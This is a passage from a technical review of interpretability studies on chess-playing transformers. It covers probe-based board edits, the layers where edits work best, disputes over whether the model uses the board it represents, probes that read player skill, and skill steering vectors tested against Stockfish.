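| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4 | 81.8 |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is less conclusive than it looks, because an edit that only stopped the model from moving the c2 pawn could score as well as one that changed the model's representation of the position. The model would then play its other moves, nearly all of which are legal with or without the pawn, so its score on the altered board would approach 100%.

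The edit lowered the share of moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%, which is evidence that it does more. Since 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal on the altered board, at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone. For the 8-layer model, the minimum is 8.6%. Karvonen's example is a queen on d3 that moves to c2, where the real board still has a pawn. The unedited model almost never makes such a move. The edited models therefore treat the vacated square as empty at least some of the time, as expected if their moves depend on the represented position.

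### Side effects and strength

The edit also disturbed the model's representation of other pieces. After Karvonen removed the c2 pawn from that representation, the probes no longer found it, but they also located White's other pawns less clearly.

There is a geometric reason to expect this. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 probe directions, but at most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a vector of 512 numbers. Some of the probe directions must therefore overlap, so subtracting one piece's direction also shifts the scores of other pieces. For example, if the directions for a pawn on c2 and a pawn on d2 had a cosine similarity of 0.3, subtracting 2 units along the first would remove 0.6 units along the second.

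The strength of the edit, $\alpha$, also matters. When it is too small, the model makes the same moves as before, and when it is too large, the model outputs random characters. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position and kept the best one, the model's moves were legal about 98% of the time. This is an upper bound, because choosing the best strength requires knowing which moves are legal. Still, it suggests that many of the failures come from edits of the wrong strength and not from a faulty representation.

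A method that sets the strength without this knowledge did slightly worse than a fixed value. It chose the strength at which the probe's score for the deleted piece would fall to −10:

$$s = \frac{A \cdot P + 10}{V \cdot P}$$

Here $A$ is the activation vector, $P$ the probe's direction and $V$ the vector to subtract. Legality was 1 to 2 percentage points lower than with the fixed strength. Karvonen also tried gradient descent, which did not beat plain subtraction. Adding the "empty" direction for the square as well as subtracting the piece's direction made the results worse, although the same kind of addition had worked well in Othello.

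### Comparing the edit with other vectors

Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on their 12-layer UCI model with about 498,000 edits, and compared the probe direction with other vectors. They also deleted the piece the model favoured, but they measured legal move probability mass instead of sampling moves. They made the edits up to 35 tokens into each game and scaled every vector to the same size relative to the activations:

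$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert\, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the vector being tested, and LayerNorm rescales activations before a layer processes them. With $\eta = 0.5$, the edit is half as long as the rescaled activation. Much smaller values of $\eta$ had little effect, and values above 5 produced nonsense.

Without an edit, the model put 41.0% of its probability on moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed. Subtracting the probe direction raised this to 88.8%. The 41.0% is close to Karvonen's starting figure for the same reason, since this model puts about 60% of its probability on its most likely move.

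A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% after the probe edit, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its size. But a random vector is an easy control to pass. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so a random edit mostly misses every direction the network uses. A stricter control would subtract the probe direction for a piece that plays no part in the move, similar to the placebo edits that researchers have used for pins in a network that takes the board as input.

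The researchers also added the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. This "patch" lowered the legal mass to 55% on the current board and gave only 62% on the later one. The team concludes that such a vector contains too much information, but a simpler explanation is that they added the later activations to the current ones instead of replacing them, which mixed two positions. The added vector also normally came from the opponent's turn, because six UCI tokens are usually three moves.

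Edits based on sparse autoencoders mostly failed. One method trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. The other took its direction from the average difference in features between positions with and without a given piece. Over about 404,000 edits, both methods left the legal mass close to the unedited model's 41%. The gains were statistically significant, as even tiny gains would be with so many cases, but they were too small to affect play.

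Success also varied by square. Among edits to Black's pieces, those to queens on a1 did worst, and those to queens on the rest of White's back row also did poorly. Davis and colleagues connect this with the model's trouble with promotion, since Black's pawns promote on that row.

### Turning one opening into another

All of these edits delete the piece the model was about to move, so they have the weakness described above. An example from Davis and colleagues avoids it by changing only the opponent's pawns. The game begins `e2e4 d7d5`, the Scandinavian Defence, and White can immediately capture Black's pawn on d5. The model assigns 75.8% probability to capturing it with the e4 pawn.

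The researchers then added this vector:

$$u = W_{\text{d7}}[p] + W_{\text{e5}}[p] - W_{\text{d5}}[p] - W_{\text{e7}}[p]$$

$W_{\text{d7}}[p]$ is the direction for a black pawn in the probe for d7, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The vector adds black pawns on d7 and e5 and removes them from d5 and e7. This gives the position after `e2e4 e7e5`, where White's pawn on e4 is blocked by Black's pawn on e5 and has nothing to capture.

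After the edit, the model gave a 76% probability to moving White's pawn on d2 and almost none to moving the pawn on e4, although the edit did not touch the e4 square. The model stopped moving the e4 pawn when the activations represented Black's pawns on different squares, as one would expect if it works out its moves from the position.

The example covers a single opening, and the edit may be imperfect. Human players usually answer `e2e4 e7e5` with the knight move g1f3, so a model trained on their games would probably favour that over moving the d2 pawn. One could check the edit by comparing the edited model's predictions with the unedited model's on the text `e2e4 e7e5`. If the edit reproduced the position exactly, the predictions should be nearly the same.

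### Where edits work best

The success of an edit depends heavily on the layer. Karvonen edited the 8-layer Chess-GPT at one layer at a time and measured the share of sampled moves that were legal on the altered board. Without an edit, that share was 41.0%.

| Layer edited | Legal moves (%) | Change from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
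| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

An edit at layer 5 alone does almost as well as the best edit over several layers, which gave 90.4%. Editing at layer 1 or 2 gives worse results than not editing. Single-layer edits need a larger $\alpha$, and a large change made before the network has computed the position probably just disrupts its later computation. At layer 8, the edit has almost no effect.

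Probes read this model's board best at layer 6, slightly after the best layer for editing. Davis and colleagues found a wider gap. Their probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8, but their edits worked best at layers 3 to 7. Edits to the initial token vectors or to the output of layer 1 had little effect, and edits after layer 7 were less effective.

The researchers explain that an edit fails if it comes before the network has encoded the information, or after later computations have already used it. They recommend editing the layer where the information first appears. That fits both chess models, but results from other networks show that it is no general rule:

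- *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested edits that change the emotion in the output of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles several kinds of media. An edit at the layer where a probe read emotion best did no better than a random direction, while edits across several middle-to-late layers were about 26 times stronger.
- *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of an edit in one experiment on Whisper, a speech recogniser. The probe worked best at layer 9 and the edit at layer 23. In HuBERT, another speech model, the two largely agreed when the property was the speaker's age, with best layers of 13 and 12.

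In Whisper, edits worked best at a much later layer than the one where probes were most accurate, while in the chess models they worked best at an earlier layer. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer to edit, and each network has to be tested separately.

Some networks also undo an edit. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations after layer 5 to flip a disc, but after layer 6 their probe's output showed the original colour again. The later layers draw on information from earlier tokens and layers that the edit did not change, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth onward. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model. An edit for happiness at a single layer faded within a few layers, but an edit over a range of layers lasted to the output. Chess-GPT seems less prone to this, because a single edit at layer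 5 works well.

### The tests on the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity are much more sceptical. They report that in most of their 24 models, the positions recovered by probes have no causal role in next-token prediction. Their evidence comes from four tests, all with a probe that reads the last layer, rather than from editing pieces as Karvonen did.

In one test, an opponent chose the legal move after which the probe's reading of the board would be most wrong. If a model's moves depended on that reading, a bad reading should often lead to an illegal move. But this opponent caused illegal moves in fewer games than one that moved at random. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves and 97% for the look-ahead opponent. Against the Lichess model, it succeeded in about 6%, compared with 11% and 39%.

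The researchers then examined the illegal moves that this opponent provoked. In the Lichess model, 81% of them were also illegal on the board decoded by the probe, so a misread board could not account for them. The share was 86% in the model trained on 10 million random games and 61% in the one trained on 500,000, which suggests that errors about piece locations matter more in weaker models.

The third test compared the gradients of two penalties, the probe's on the board and the model's on the next token. Each gradient is a list of 768 numbers showing how a small change to each number in the last layer's vector would raise or lower the penalty. If both penalties depended on the same information, the gradients should tend to point in similar directions. Averaged over 10,000 games, the cosine distance between them was 0.966 to 0.990 for the six next-token models, where 1 means perpendicular.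 The researchers conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

The fourth test was training the probe and the network together. The probe could then read the board almost perfectly from the last layer, but the gradients stayed nearly perpendicular and the Lichess model's legal-move rate hardly changed (99.85% without joint training, 99.83% with it). The table shows how often that model failed against two of the opponents, with and without joint training.

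| Opening | Opponent | Next-token training (%) | With joint probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 10 moves | Look-ahead | 39 | 35 |
| Familiar, 10 moves | Random moves | 11 | 8 |
| 60 random moves | Look-ahead | 86 | 80 |
| 60 random moves | Random moves | 50 | 34 |

Balogh and Jelasity describe the effect of joint training as negligible. That is fair for familiar openings and for the models trained on random games, where joint training sometimes made results slightly worse. But after 60 random moves, it cut the Lichess model's failures against random play by about a third. Each model was trained only once, so this could be chance, and it remains an open question whether better board tracking helps in unfamiliar positions.

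### Do the results conflict?

If changing the board in a model's last layer has no effect on the move, that probably doesn't conflict with the model using the position in its middle layers, although this is an interpretation of the evidence that no experiment has tested directly. After the last layer, the only step left turns the final vector into token scores, so information about the position can affect the move only if it lies along the directions that this step uses. A network that had already used the position to work out the move would no longer need it there, even if a probe could still find the board in the last layer.

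The best support comes from Karvonen's results by layer. In the 8-layer Chess-GPT, edits at layer 5 made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, so the model clearly uses what the probe finds there. The same kind of edit at layer 8 made 42.5% legal, compared with 41.0% with no edit. Testing only the last layer would have led to the same conclusion that Balogh and Jelasity reached, that the board has almost no connection to the moves.

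Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found a related difference between the last layer and the others. They trained a model on two versions of Othello with the same rules but scrambled move tokens. A single rotation converts the model's activations for games in one version into those for the other. When they applied the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the model predicted moves in the other version almost perfectly. At layer 8, the last, the rotation worked early in the game but became less effective as the game went on. They explain that a change at the last layer can only relabel the output, not redirect the computation that produced it. Because the rotation changes the whole vector, this result is only indirect evidence about edits to a single piece.

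The nearly perpendicular gradients are also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the position. At the last layer, the gradient for the next token must be a combination of the tokens' output vectors. The vocabulary has 71 tokens, so this gradient lies within at most 71 of the 768 dimensions. The board probe has separate directions for 13 classes on each of 64 squares and can use all 768 dimensions. Even if the middle layers relied completely on the position, there would be little reason to expect the two gradients to line up at the last layer.

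The illegal moves that are also illegal on the probed board may occur because the model represents the position correctly but applies the rules incorrectly. In the 2021 model trained on 200,000 games, nearly all errors in choosing a destination involved a blocked path or a king left in check, and almost none involved the wrong kind of piece. Such errors would look the same as those Balogh and Jelasity found, because the probe would recover the right board and the move would be illegal on it. Their test therefore shows that errors in the board are not the main cause of illegal moves, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the board.

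There is some evidence against this reading. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a 28-layer language model trained on board positions with reinforcement learning. The researchers took pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the activations at the answer token for one board with those for the other. This changed the model's move to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs at layer 25, but had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, so the useful layers can come very late. The result doesn't contradict the chess edits, because this model is given the position instead of working it out from moves, and it has three layers left after layer 25. But it does show that findings about one network's middle layers may not hold for another's.

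A model may also have more than one way to find a legal move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board. It suggests that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits still worked in those late positions, cutting the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A model can therefore respond strongly to an edited position without depending on the full position for every move. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from the Othello edits that the model relies on its representation of the board, which is a fair conclusion if it allows that the model may also use other methods.

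### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would be to train probes at every layer of Balogh and Jelasity's models, edit the same positions one layer at a time, and include a control that removes an irrelevant piece. The models are public, and their design is close to that of Davis and colleagues' models. The edits should also make new moves legal, such as by removing a pawn that blocks a bishop, because a ban on one piece's moves could not add new ones.

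*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a test on Sudoku that could be adapted to chess. The researchers changed a model's activations to indicate that a digit was already present in the row, column and box of a cell, and measured how far the score for placing that digit fell. The drop was largest at layer 4 and stayed large through layer 8, and the edit changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases.

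If the interpretation above is right, edits to the 2026 chess models should work in the middle layers and fail at the last one. If they fail at every layer, the probes find a position that these models don't use, and the results of Karvonen and of Davis and colleagues would hold only for the networks they tested.

Erasing the position that probes find from the activations would also test whether the model uses it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's two directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes, so that layer held no second linear copy of the board. A chess version would have to erase one square at a time, because the directions for all 64 squares, at 12 per square, could fill the entire vector of 768 numbers. If the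 model uses the position, erasing a square in the middle layers should disrupt the moves that depend on that square and leave the others mostly intact.

Researchers could also start from the illegal moves that the look-ahead opponent provokes. For each one, they would check whether the board decoded by a middle-layer probe differs from the true position and, if so, edit the activations to represent the true position. If the model then plays a legal move, the incorrect board caused the error. If the move is still illegal, the error comes from how the model works out moves from a position.

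## Can the model tell how strong the players are?

The model can tell how strong the players are to some extent. Karvonen trained a linear probe on the 16-layer Chess-GPT that distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, although the model never receives a rating. But the test leaves out everyone in between, who make up most of the players in the training games. Some of the accuracy may also come from cues such as the choice of opening rather than the quality of the moves.

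### Why predicting moves rewards an estimate of strength

Suppose a model knows how players of each strength tend to move, but not how strong this player is. Its best forecast is an average over the possible strengths, weighted by how likely each one is given the game so far:

$$P(m \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, P(m \mid h, k)$$

Here $h$ is the record of the game, $m$ a possible next move and $k$ a level of strength.

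For example, suppose that strong players decline a certain kind of trap 60% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. If the player is equally likely to be strong or weak, the forecast is 40%. Once the player has declined such a trap, the probability that the player is strong becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

The forecast chance that the player avoids the next similar trap is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. If the player had fallen for the first trap, the probability that the player is strong and the forecast would both have dropped to 33%.

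A model that always forecasts 40% has an average penalty of 0.673 on the second trap. Updating on what the player did at the first trap lowers this to 0.659, and knowing the player's strength for certain would lower it to 0.587. The gain from one observation is small, but it recurs across millions of games.

The evidence also accumulates. Each declined trap multiplies the odds of "strong" by three, so two in a row make them 9 to 1. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) builds a rating system on this kind of accumulation. The system adds up how much better or worse each move is than the player's rating suggests, and corrects the rating when the total crosses a threshold. The resulting ratings follow changes in skill faster than standard Elo ratings. Zhou, Fu and Yang warn that single moves are very noisy evidence, so real odds move far more slowly than in the example.

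The argument applies to any text that comes from a mixture of sources. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can reach the lowest possible next-token penalty only if it uses the earlier tokens to narrow down the source. The paper trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which the best possible penalty at every position could be calculated, and the models' penalties converged to those values. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports similar experiments, in which a linear projection of the final residual stream recovered the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the source's hidden states. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable way to look for an estimate of player strength in a chess model. However, the theory describes ideal predictors, and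 a real chess model may fall well short of one.

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) did a version of this calculation in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*. They trained seven simple models, one on the games of each rating band, and assigned each new game to the band whose model gave the game's moves the highest probability. With equal prior odds, this is the same as choosing the most probable band in the formula above. Each model predicts a move from only the previous four and has no representation of the board. After 16 half-moves (eight by each player), the method picked the right band for 31.7% of games, compared with 14.3% by chance.

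### Reading ratings from Chess-GPT

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's numerical rating. It read the activations between turns 25 and 35 because a few opening moves provide little evidence of skill. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the same probe on an untrained network.

Most of the games are rated between 1550 and 1900, which makes these errors hard to interpret. If the ratings followed a bell curve with half of them in that range, always guessing the average would give an error of about 200 points, so the probe on the untrained network probably does no better than that. The probe on Chess-GPT cuts the error by about 30%.

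Karvonen then switched to an easier task, classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050.

| Model | Trained network (%) | Untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6 | 70.2 |
| 16 layers | 90.5 | 69.3 |

An earlier version of the experiment, with cut-offs at 1516 and 2029, gave 89% for the trained network and 66% for the untrained one, so the exact cut-offs matter little.

The skill probes are most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board probes peak about three quarters of the way through. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the position and a range of candidate moves while it estimates skill in parallel, and that this estimate then influences its choice of move in the final layers. A simpler possibility is that the probes pick up skill from the model's prediction of the next character. The last layers hold that prediction, which differs between strong and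 weak games, so a probe there could detect the player's strength without the model making any separate estimate of skill. The skill vectors in the next section test more directly whether the model uses such an estimate.

The probes on untrained networks also become more accurate with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain. This may be because each random attention layer mixes more of the earlier characters into the current vector, so deeper layers contain more information about the game. If so, part of the rise in accuracy across the trained network's layers may not come from training.

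Karvonen also applied the probe to 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as weak. The mixture argument predicts this, since random moves look much more like beginners' play than experts'. But the probe has only two possible outputs and these games are unlike either group, so it might classify anything unusual as weak. A better test would insert one or two blunders into strong players' games and check whether the probe's score falls in proportion.

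### What else could reveal the rating

Karvonen tested the probes on held-out games, at every layer, in two trained models and in untrained networks of the same design. These controls show that training makes ratings easier to read, but they don't show what the probe responds to. Karvonen notes that the probe could be responding to a feature mostly correlated with skill.

The opening is the most obvious place to look for signs of the players' strength. The models of Zhong and colleagues identified the rating band better from the first 16 half-moves than from the first 100, where accuracy fell to 26.8%. The drop was steepest at the two ends of the scale, from 43.3% to 15.3% for players rated 2250 or more and from 37.2% to 22.3% for those rated 1000 or below. The researchers suggest that novices play erratically and experts depart from common patterns. An ideal classifier would never get worse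 with more evidence, so the drop also shows how little such simple models can extract from the middle of a game, where most sequences of moves are new to them. Still, their results on the opening moves show that a program with no representation of the board can partly infer a rating from the players' choice of opening alone.

Players usually meet others with similar ratings, so Black's mistakes are also evidence of White's strength. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) withheld each player's rating from the network that estimated the other's, so that it could not simply give a similar number. Chess-GPT reads both players' moves, and Karvonen did not test games between players of very different strength.

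Lichess gives players a separate rating for each category of time control, the amount of thinking time each player gets. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that a player rated 1800 in "Rapid" is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in "Blitz", a faster format. If the probe's games mix formats, the same rating label can stand for different levels of skill, and signs of hurried play could help the probe predict the rating. Karvonen did not report results by format.

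Using the probe only on turns 25 to 35 partly controls for game length, because the move numbers are then roughly the same in every game. It also excludes games that ended earlier, including many lost through a quick blunder.

Karvonen doesn't report the sizes of the two classes either. The average rating in the training games is 1690, 140 points above the lower cut-off and 360 below the upper one, so weak players probably outnumber strong ones unless Karvonen balanced the sample. If there were twice as many weak players as strong ones, a probe that always predicted "weak" would score 67%, close to the untrained networks' results.

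The mixture argument implies that a good predictor should use every sign of strength, including the opening. But a probe that relied only on clues like the opening would not show that the model judges how good the moves are. One could test whether the probe does this by using games that share the same opening and time control, and by training a simple classifier on the text of the same games.

Balogh and Jelasity's public models offer another control. Some were trained only on random legal games, which contain no player skill to estimate, yet they still track the board fairly well. If a probe predicted human players' ratings as accurately from these models as from a model trained on human games, the information it used would come from the position and not from a learned estimate of strength.

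No one appears to have run these tests, and Karvonen's 2024 probes seem to be the only ones that read player ratings from a model trained on move strings. Newer studies of skill, such as *Playing Dumb* (2026) and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), examine networks that receive a rating as input, so they don't need to infer it.

### How accurate are other rating estimators?

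Several systems estimate ratings directly from games, which gives some idea of how much information a single game contains.

| Estimator | Evidence | Task | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's probe | Moves up to turns 25 to 35 | Below 1550 or above 2050 | 90.5% | 69.3%, untrained network |
| *Predicting Chess Player Rating Based on a Single Game* | One game | Lowest-rated or highest-rated players | 79.3% | |
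| Zhong and colleagues | 16 half-moves | Seven rating bands | 31.7% | 14.3%, chance |
| Kuboki and colleagues | One game | Eight 200-point bands | 32.2% | 12.5%, chance |
| Kuboki and colleagues | 20 games | Eight 200-point bands | 86.2% | 12.5%, chance |
| Karvonen's probe | Moves up to turns 25 to 35 | Rating as a number | Error of 150 points | 215 points, untrained network |
| Omori and Tadepalli | One game, no clock times | Rating as a number | Error of 239 points | 346 points, average rating |
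| Omori and Tadepalli | One game with clock times | Rating as a number | Error of 182 points | 346 points, average rating |

The closest match to Karvonen's classification is *Predicting Chess Player Rating Based on a Single Game* (2023), which also compares only the two ends of the scale. Its accuracy drops when the rating brackets widen to include more players. Karvonen's accuracy would probably drop too if the test included players between 1550 and 2050. The most useful features in the 2023 study relate to opening theory and engine evaluations.

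Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, estimate a player's strength from the score of a network trained to rank players, the probability of the player's moves under nine versions of Maia (a family of networks that imitate human players at different ratings), and the size of the player's mistakes as judged by a strong engine. Removing the ranking score lowered one-game accuracy from 32.2% to 27.5%, and removing the Maia probabilities lowered it to 28.3%. Removing the mistake sizes lowered it only to 31.5%, so they add little once the Maia probabilities are included. These probabilities are also the $P(m \mid h, k)$ of the mixture formula, so a model that has learned to predict moves at each level already has much of what it needs to estimate strength.

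A single game was enough to place a player in the right band or a neighbouring one 78.8% of the time, and 20 games from the same band were enough 100% of the time. One game therefore gives only a rough idea of a player's strength, whatever the method, so Karvonen's average error of 150 points is not surprising.

Karvonen's probe compares better with Omori and Tadepalli's network than the raw errors suggest. They trained their network for this task on about a million games, and it reads every position in a game. Without clock times, it cut the error of a constant guess by 31%, and the probe cut it by about the same proportion. The probe needed only 10,000 labelled games and computes a single weighted sum of 512 numbers. The match is only approximate because the two sets of games differ, and theirs has a much wider spread of ratings. It still suggests that Chess-GPT's activations contain a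 useful part of the information a game gives about its players' strength.

Adding clock times reduced the error by a further 57 points on average and by 92 points in Bullet, a very fast format. Chess-GPT has no access to clock times.

### Which hidden facts are worth keeping

Karvonen compares the skill probe to a 2017 result from OpenAI. Researchers there trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a linear probe trained on only 232 labelled examples classified the reviews' sentiment better than earlier systems. Whether a review is positive affects its later words, just as a player's strength affects later moves.

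Some commentators on the chess work also argue that, because training rewards a model only for its predictions, the model needs to represent only the facts about a game that affect which moves are likely to come next. On this view, a model should track the players' strength because it affects which moves are likely, but could represent a piece imprecisely if that piece has no bearing on any plausible move. The model may still keep some useless facts, by accident or because training has not yet removed them.

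Riechers and colleagues make this idea precise by treating two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same forecasts for the whole future. An ideal predictor needs to distinguish only histories that are not equivalent. Two games that reach the same position can therefore count as different if one contains several blunders and the other none. History can also help networks that see the board. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found that adding the last 20 moves to the position raised the accuracy of predicting human moves by 5.24 percentage points. Otter also receives the players' ratings, so much of this gain may come from habits and plans rather than signs of strength.

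By the same reasoning, a model needs only a rough estimate of strength, and it gains almost nothing from telling a 1700 player from a 1750 player. Suppose two neighbouring groups of players decline the trap 42% and 38% of the time, instead of 60% and 20%. Knowing a player's group would then lower the average penalty by only 0.0008, about a hundredth of the gain in the original example.

That could explain why the probes separate distant ratings well and nearby ones poorly. But a single game also provides little evidence about small differences in strength, which would produce the same pattern even in a model that discarded no information. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train a dedicated estimator on the same games and ratings, with the same moves as input. If the estimator were much more accurate than the probe, either the model discards information about strength or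 it stores that information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

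## What do skill vectors do to playing strength?

In ordinary games, a skill vector can weaken a move-string model a great deal but strengthen it only slightly. Karvonen built one for Chess-GPT from the difference between its activations in strong and weak games. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector to the 16-layer model raised its rating by about 23 Elo points, and subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490. In games that began with 20 random moves, where the model plays much worse, adding the vector raised the rating by about 230 points. No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a move-string model in 2025 or 2026.

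### Building the vector

Karvonen ran 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games through the model and averaged the activations of each group between turns 25 and 35. The skill vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_l = \bar{a}_l^{\,\text{strong}} - \bar{a}_l^{\,\text{weak}}$$

During play, a program adds $\alpha v_l$ to the residual stream at each chosen layer, in the same way as for board edits.

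A positive $\alpha$ should raise the level of play and a negative one should lower it. $\alpha v_l$ is added at every token, including the opening moves, although the vector comes from the middle of games. This needs no extra computation, because each MLP already adds a fixed list of numbers, its bias, to its output, and adding $\alpha v_l$ to the bias once has the same effect.

These settings worked best for each model:

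| Model | Aim | Layers | Scale $\alpha$ | Scale × number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Raise strength | 11 to 15 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 16 layers | Lower strength | 1 to 15 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 8 layers | Raise strength | 4 to 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 layers | Lower strength | 3 to 7 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The last column roughly estimates each edit's total size, because what one layer adds stays in the residual stream for the next. If the vectors are similar from layer to layer, the positive edit moves the activations by about half the average gap between weak and strong games. The negative edits are two and a half to three times as large.

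As with board edits, adding a skill vector at too large a scale makes the model output illegal moves and then random characters, so Karvonen kept only settings that left more than 98% of moves legal.

A second way to build the vector is to subtract the rating probe's weights for "low skill" from its weights for "high skill". Karvonen scaled the result to length 1 before applying a multiple of it. The table shows the model's score against Stockfish level 0 with each vector, counting a draw as half a win.

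| Test | Averaged activations (%) | Probe weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise strength after random moves, 16 layers | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Raise strength after random moves, 8 layers | 31.3 | 24.7 |
| Lower strength from normal start, 16 layers | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Lower strength from normal start, 8 layers | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Karvonen describes the averaged vector as better in every test. The scores support this for raising strength, although the difference for the 16-layer model is small enough to be chance. But for lowering strength, the probe vector reduced the scores more than the averaged vector did.

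The probe's weight vector and the averaged vector can point in different directions. The probe is trained to separate the two groups, so its weights can include components that only cancel out irrelevant variation. The averaged vector describes how activations differ between strong and weak games, which may make it the better choice for editing activations.

Both methods add the same vector in every position, which assumes that strong play differs from weak play in the same direction everywhere. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which studies language models more generally, concludes that a constant vector is unreliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in different directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average difference and the strength of the effect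 across 50 behaviours, so researchers have to find good settings by trial.

### Results against Stockfish

Each model played 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish level 0, which was limited to 100,000 positions per move. Games stopped at turn 90, and a side won if Stockfish judged it to be ahead by more than a pawn. In half of the conditions, games began with 20 random moves.

Percentages near 0 or 100 are hard to compare with those near 50, so it helps to convert them to Elo differences. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives

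$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{S}{1 - S}$$

where $S$ is the score as a fraction. The unedited 16-layer model scored 69.6% from the normal start. The ratio is 0.696/0.304, or 2.29, and $D$ is +144. With the vector added, the score was 72.3% and $D$ is +167, a gain of 23 points. With the vector reversed, the score was 11.9% and $D$ is −348, a loss of 492 points.

After random moves, the same steps give −279 for the unedited model and −48 with the vector added, a gain of about 230 points.

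| Model and start | No vector (%) | Added (%) | Reversed (%) | Elo change, added | Elo change, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 | +23 | −492 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 | +36 | −491 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 | +232 | −202 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 | +155 | −279 |

The gains in games from the normal starting position are small but probably real. With 5,000 games per condition, chance would rarely shift the difference between two scores near 70% by more than 1.8 percentage points, and the 16-layer model gained 2.7. However, Karvonen reports results for the best settings found, which tends to exaggerate small gains.

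Changes in the test conditions affect the score more than the vector does here. In an earlier match, the same model scored 64% against level 0, about 45 Elo points below the 69.6% result. *Mixture of Masters* measured 54.1%, about 115 points below that result, under a rule that a single illegal move loses the game.

The large losses are harder to interpret, because almost any sufficiently disruptive edit would make a model play worse. Karvonen did not report a control with a random vector of the same length. The weakened model might be imitating weak players or just making more errors of every kind, including illegal moves. Even if 98% of its moves were legal, the model would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only 45% of games, compared with 92% at the usual 99.8%. To help distinguish imitation from a general increase in errors, one could test whether the weakened model predicts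 low-rated players' moves better than the original does.

The closest recent work, *Playing Dumb*, steers a network that receives the players' ratings, so it doesn't replicate this test.

### Does the model play below its ability?

Karvonen's explanation for the large gain after random moves is that Chess-GPT learned to predict moves, not to win, so it predicts more weak moves after such an opening. This fits the results of the rating probe, which classified nearly all such games as weak. On this view, the vector raises the skill estimate that the later layers use, and the model then uses ability it already had.

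The difference in gains gives some support to the idea. A vector that simply improved every move would probably give a large gain in normal games too, but it gained only 23 points in those games, compared with 232 in the others. Karvonen attributes the small gain to a ceiling, because the average rating in the training games is 1690, above the model's own strength.

That comparison needs a common scale. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates Stockfish level 1 at 1467, 147 points above level 0. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured level 1 at 1552 on Lichess, 85 points higher. If the same offset applies to level 0, Chess-GPT plays at about 1550 on the Lichess scale. This is still below 1690, so the ceiling is plausible, though the estimate is rough.

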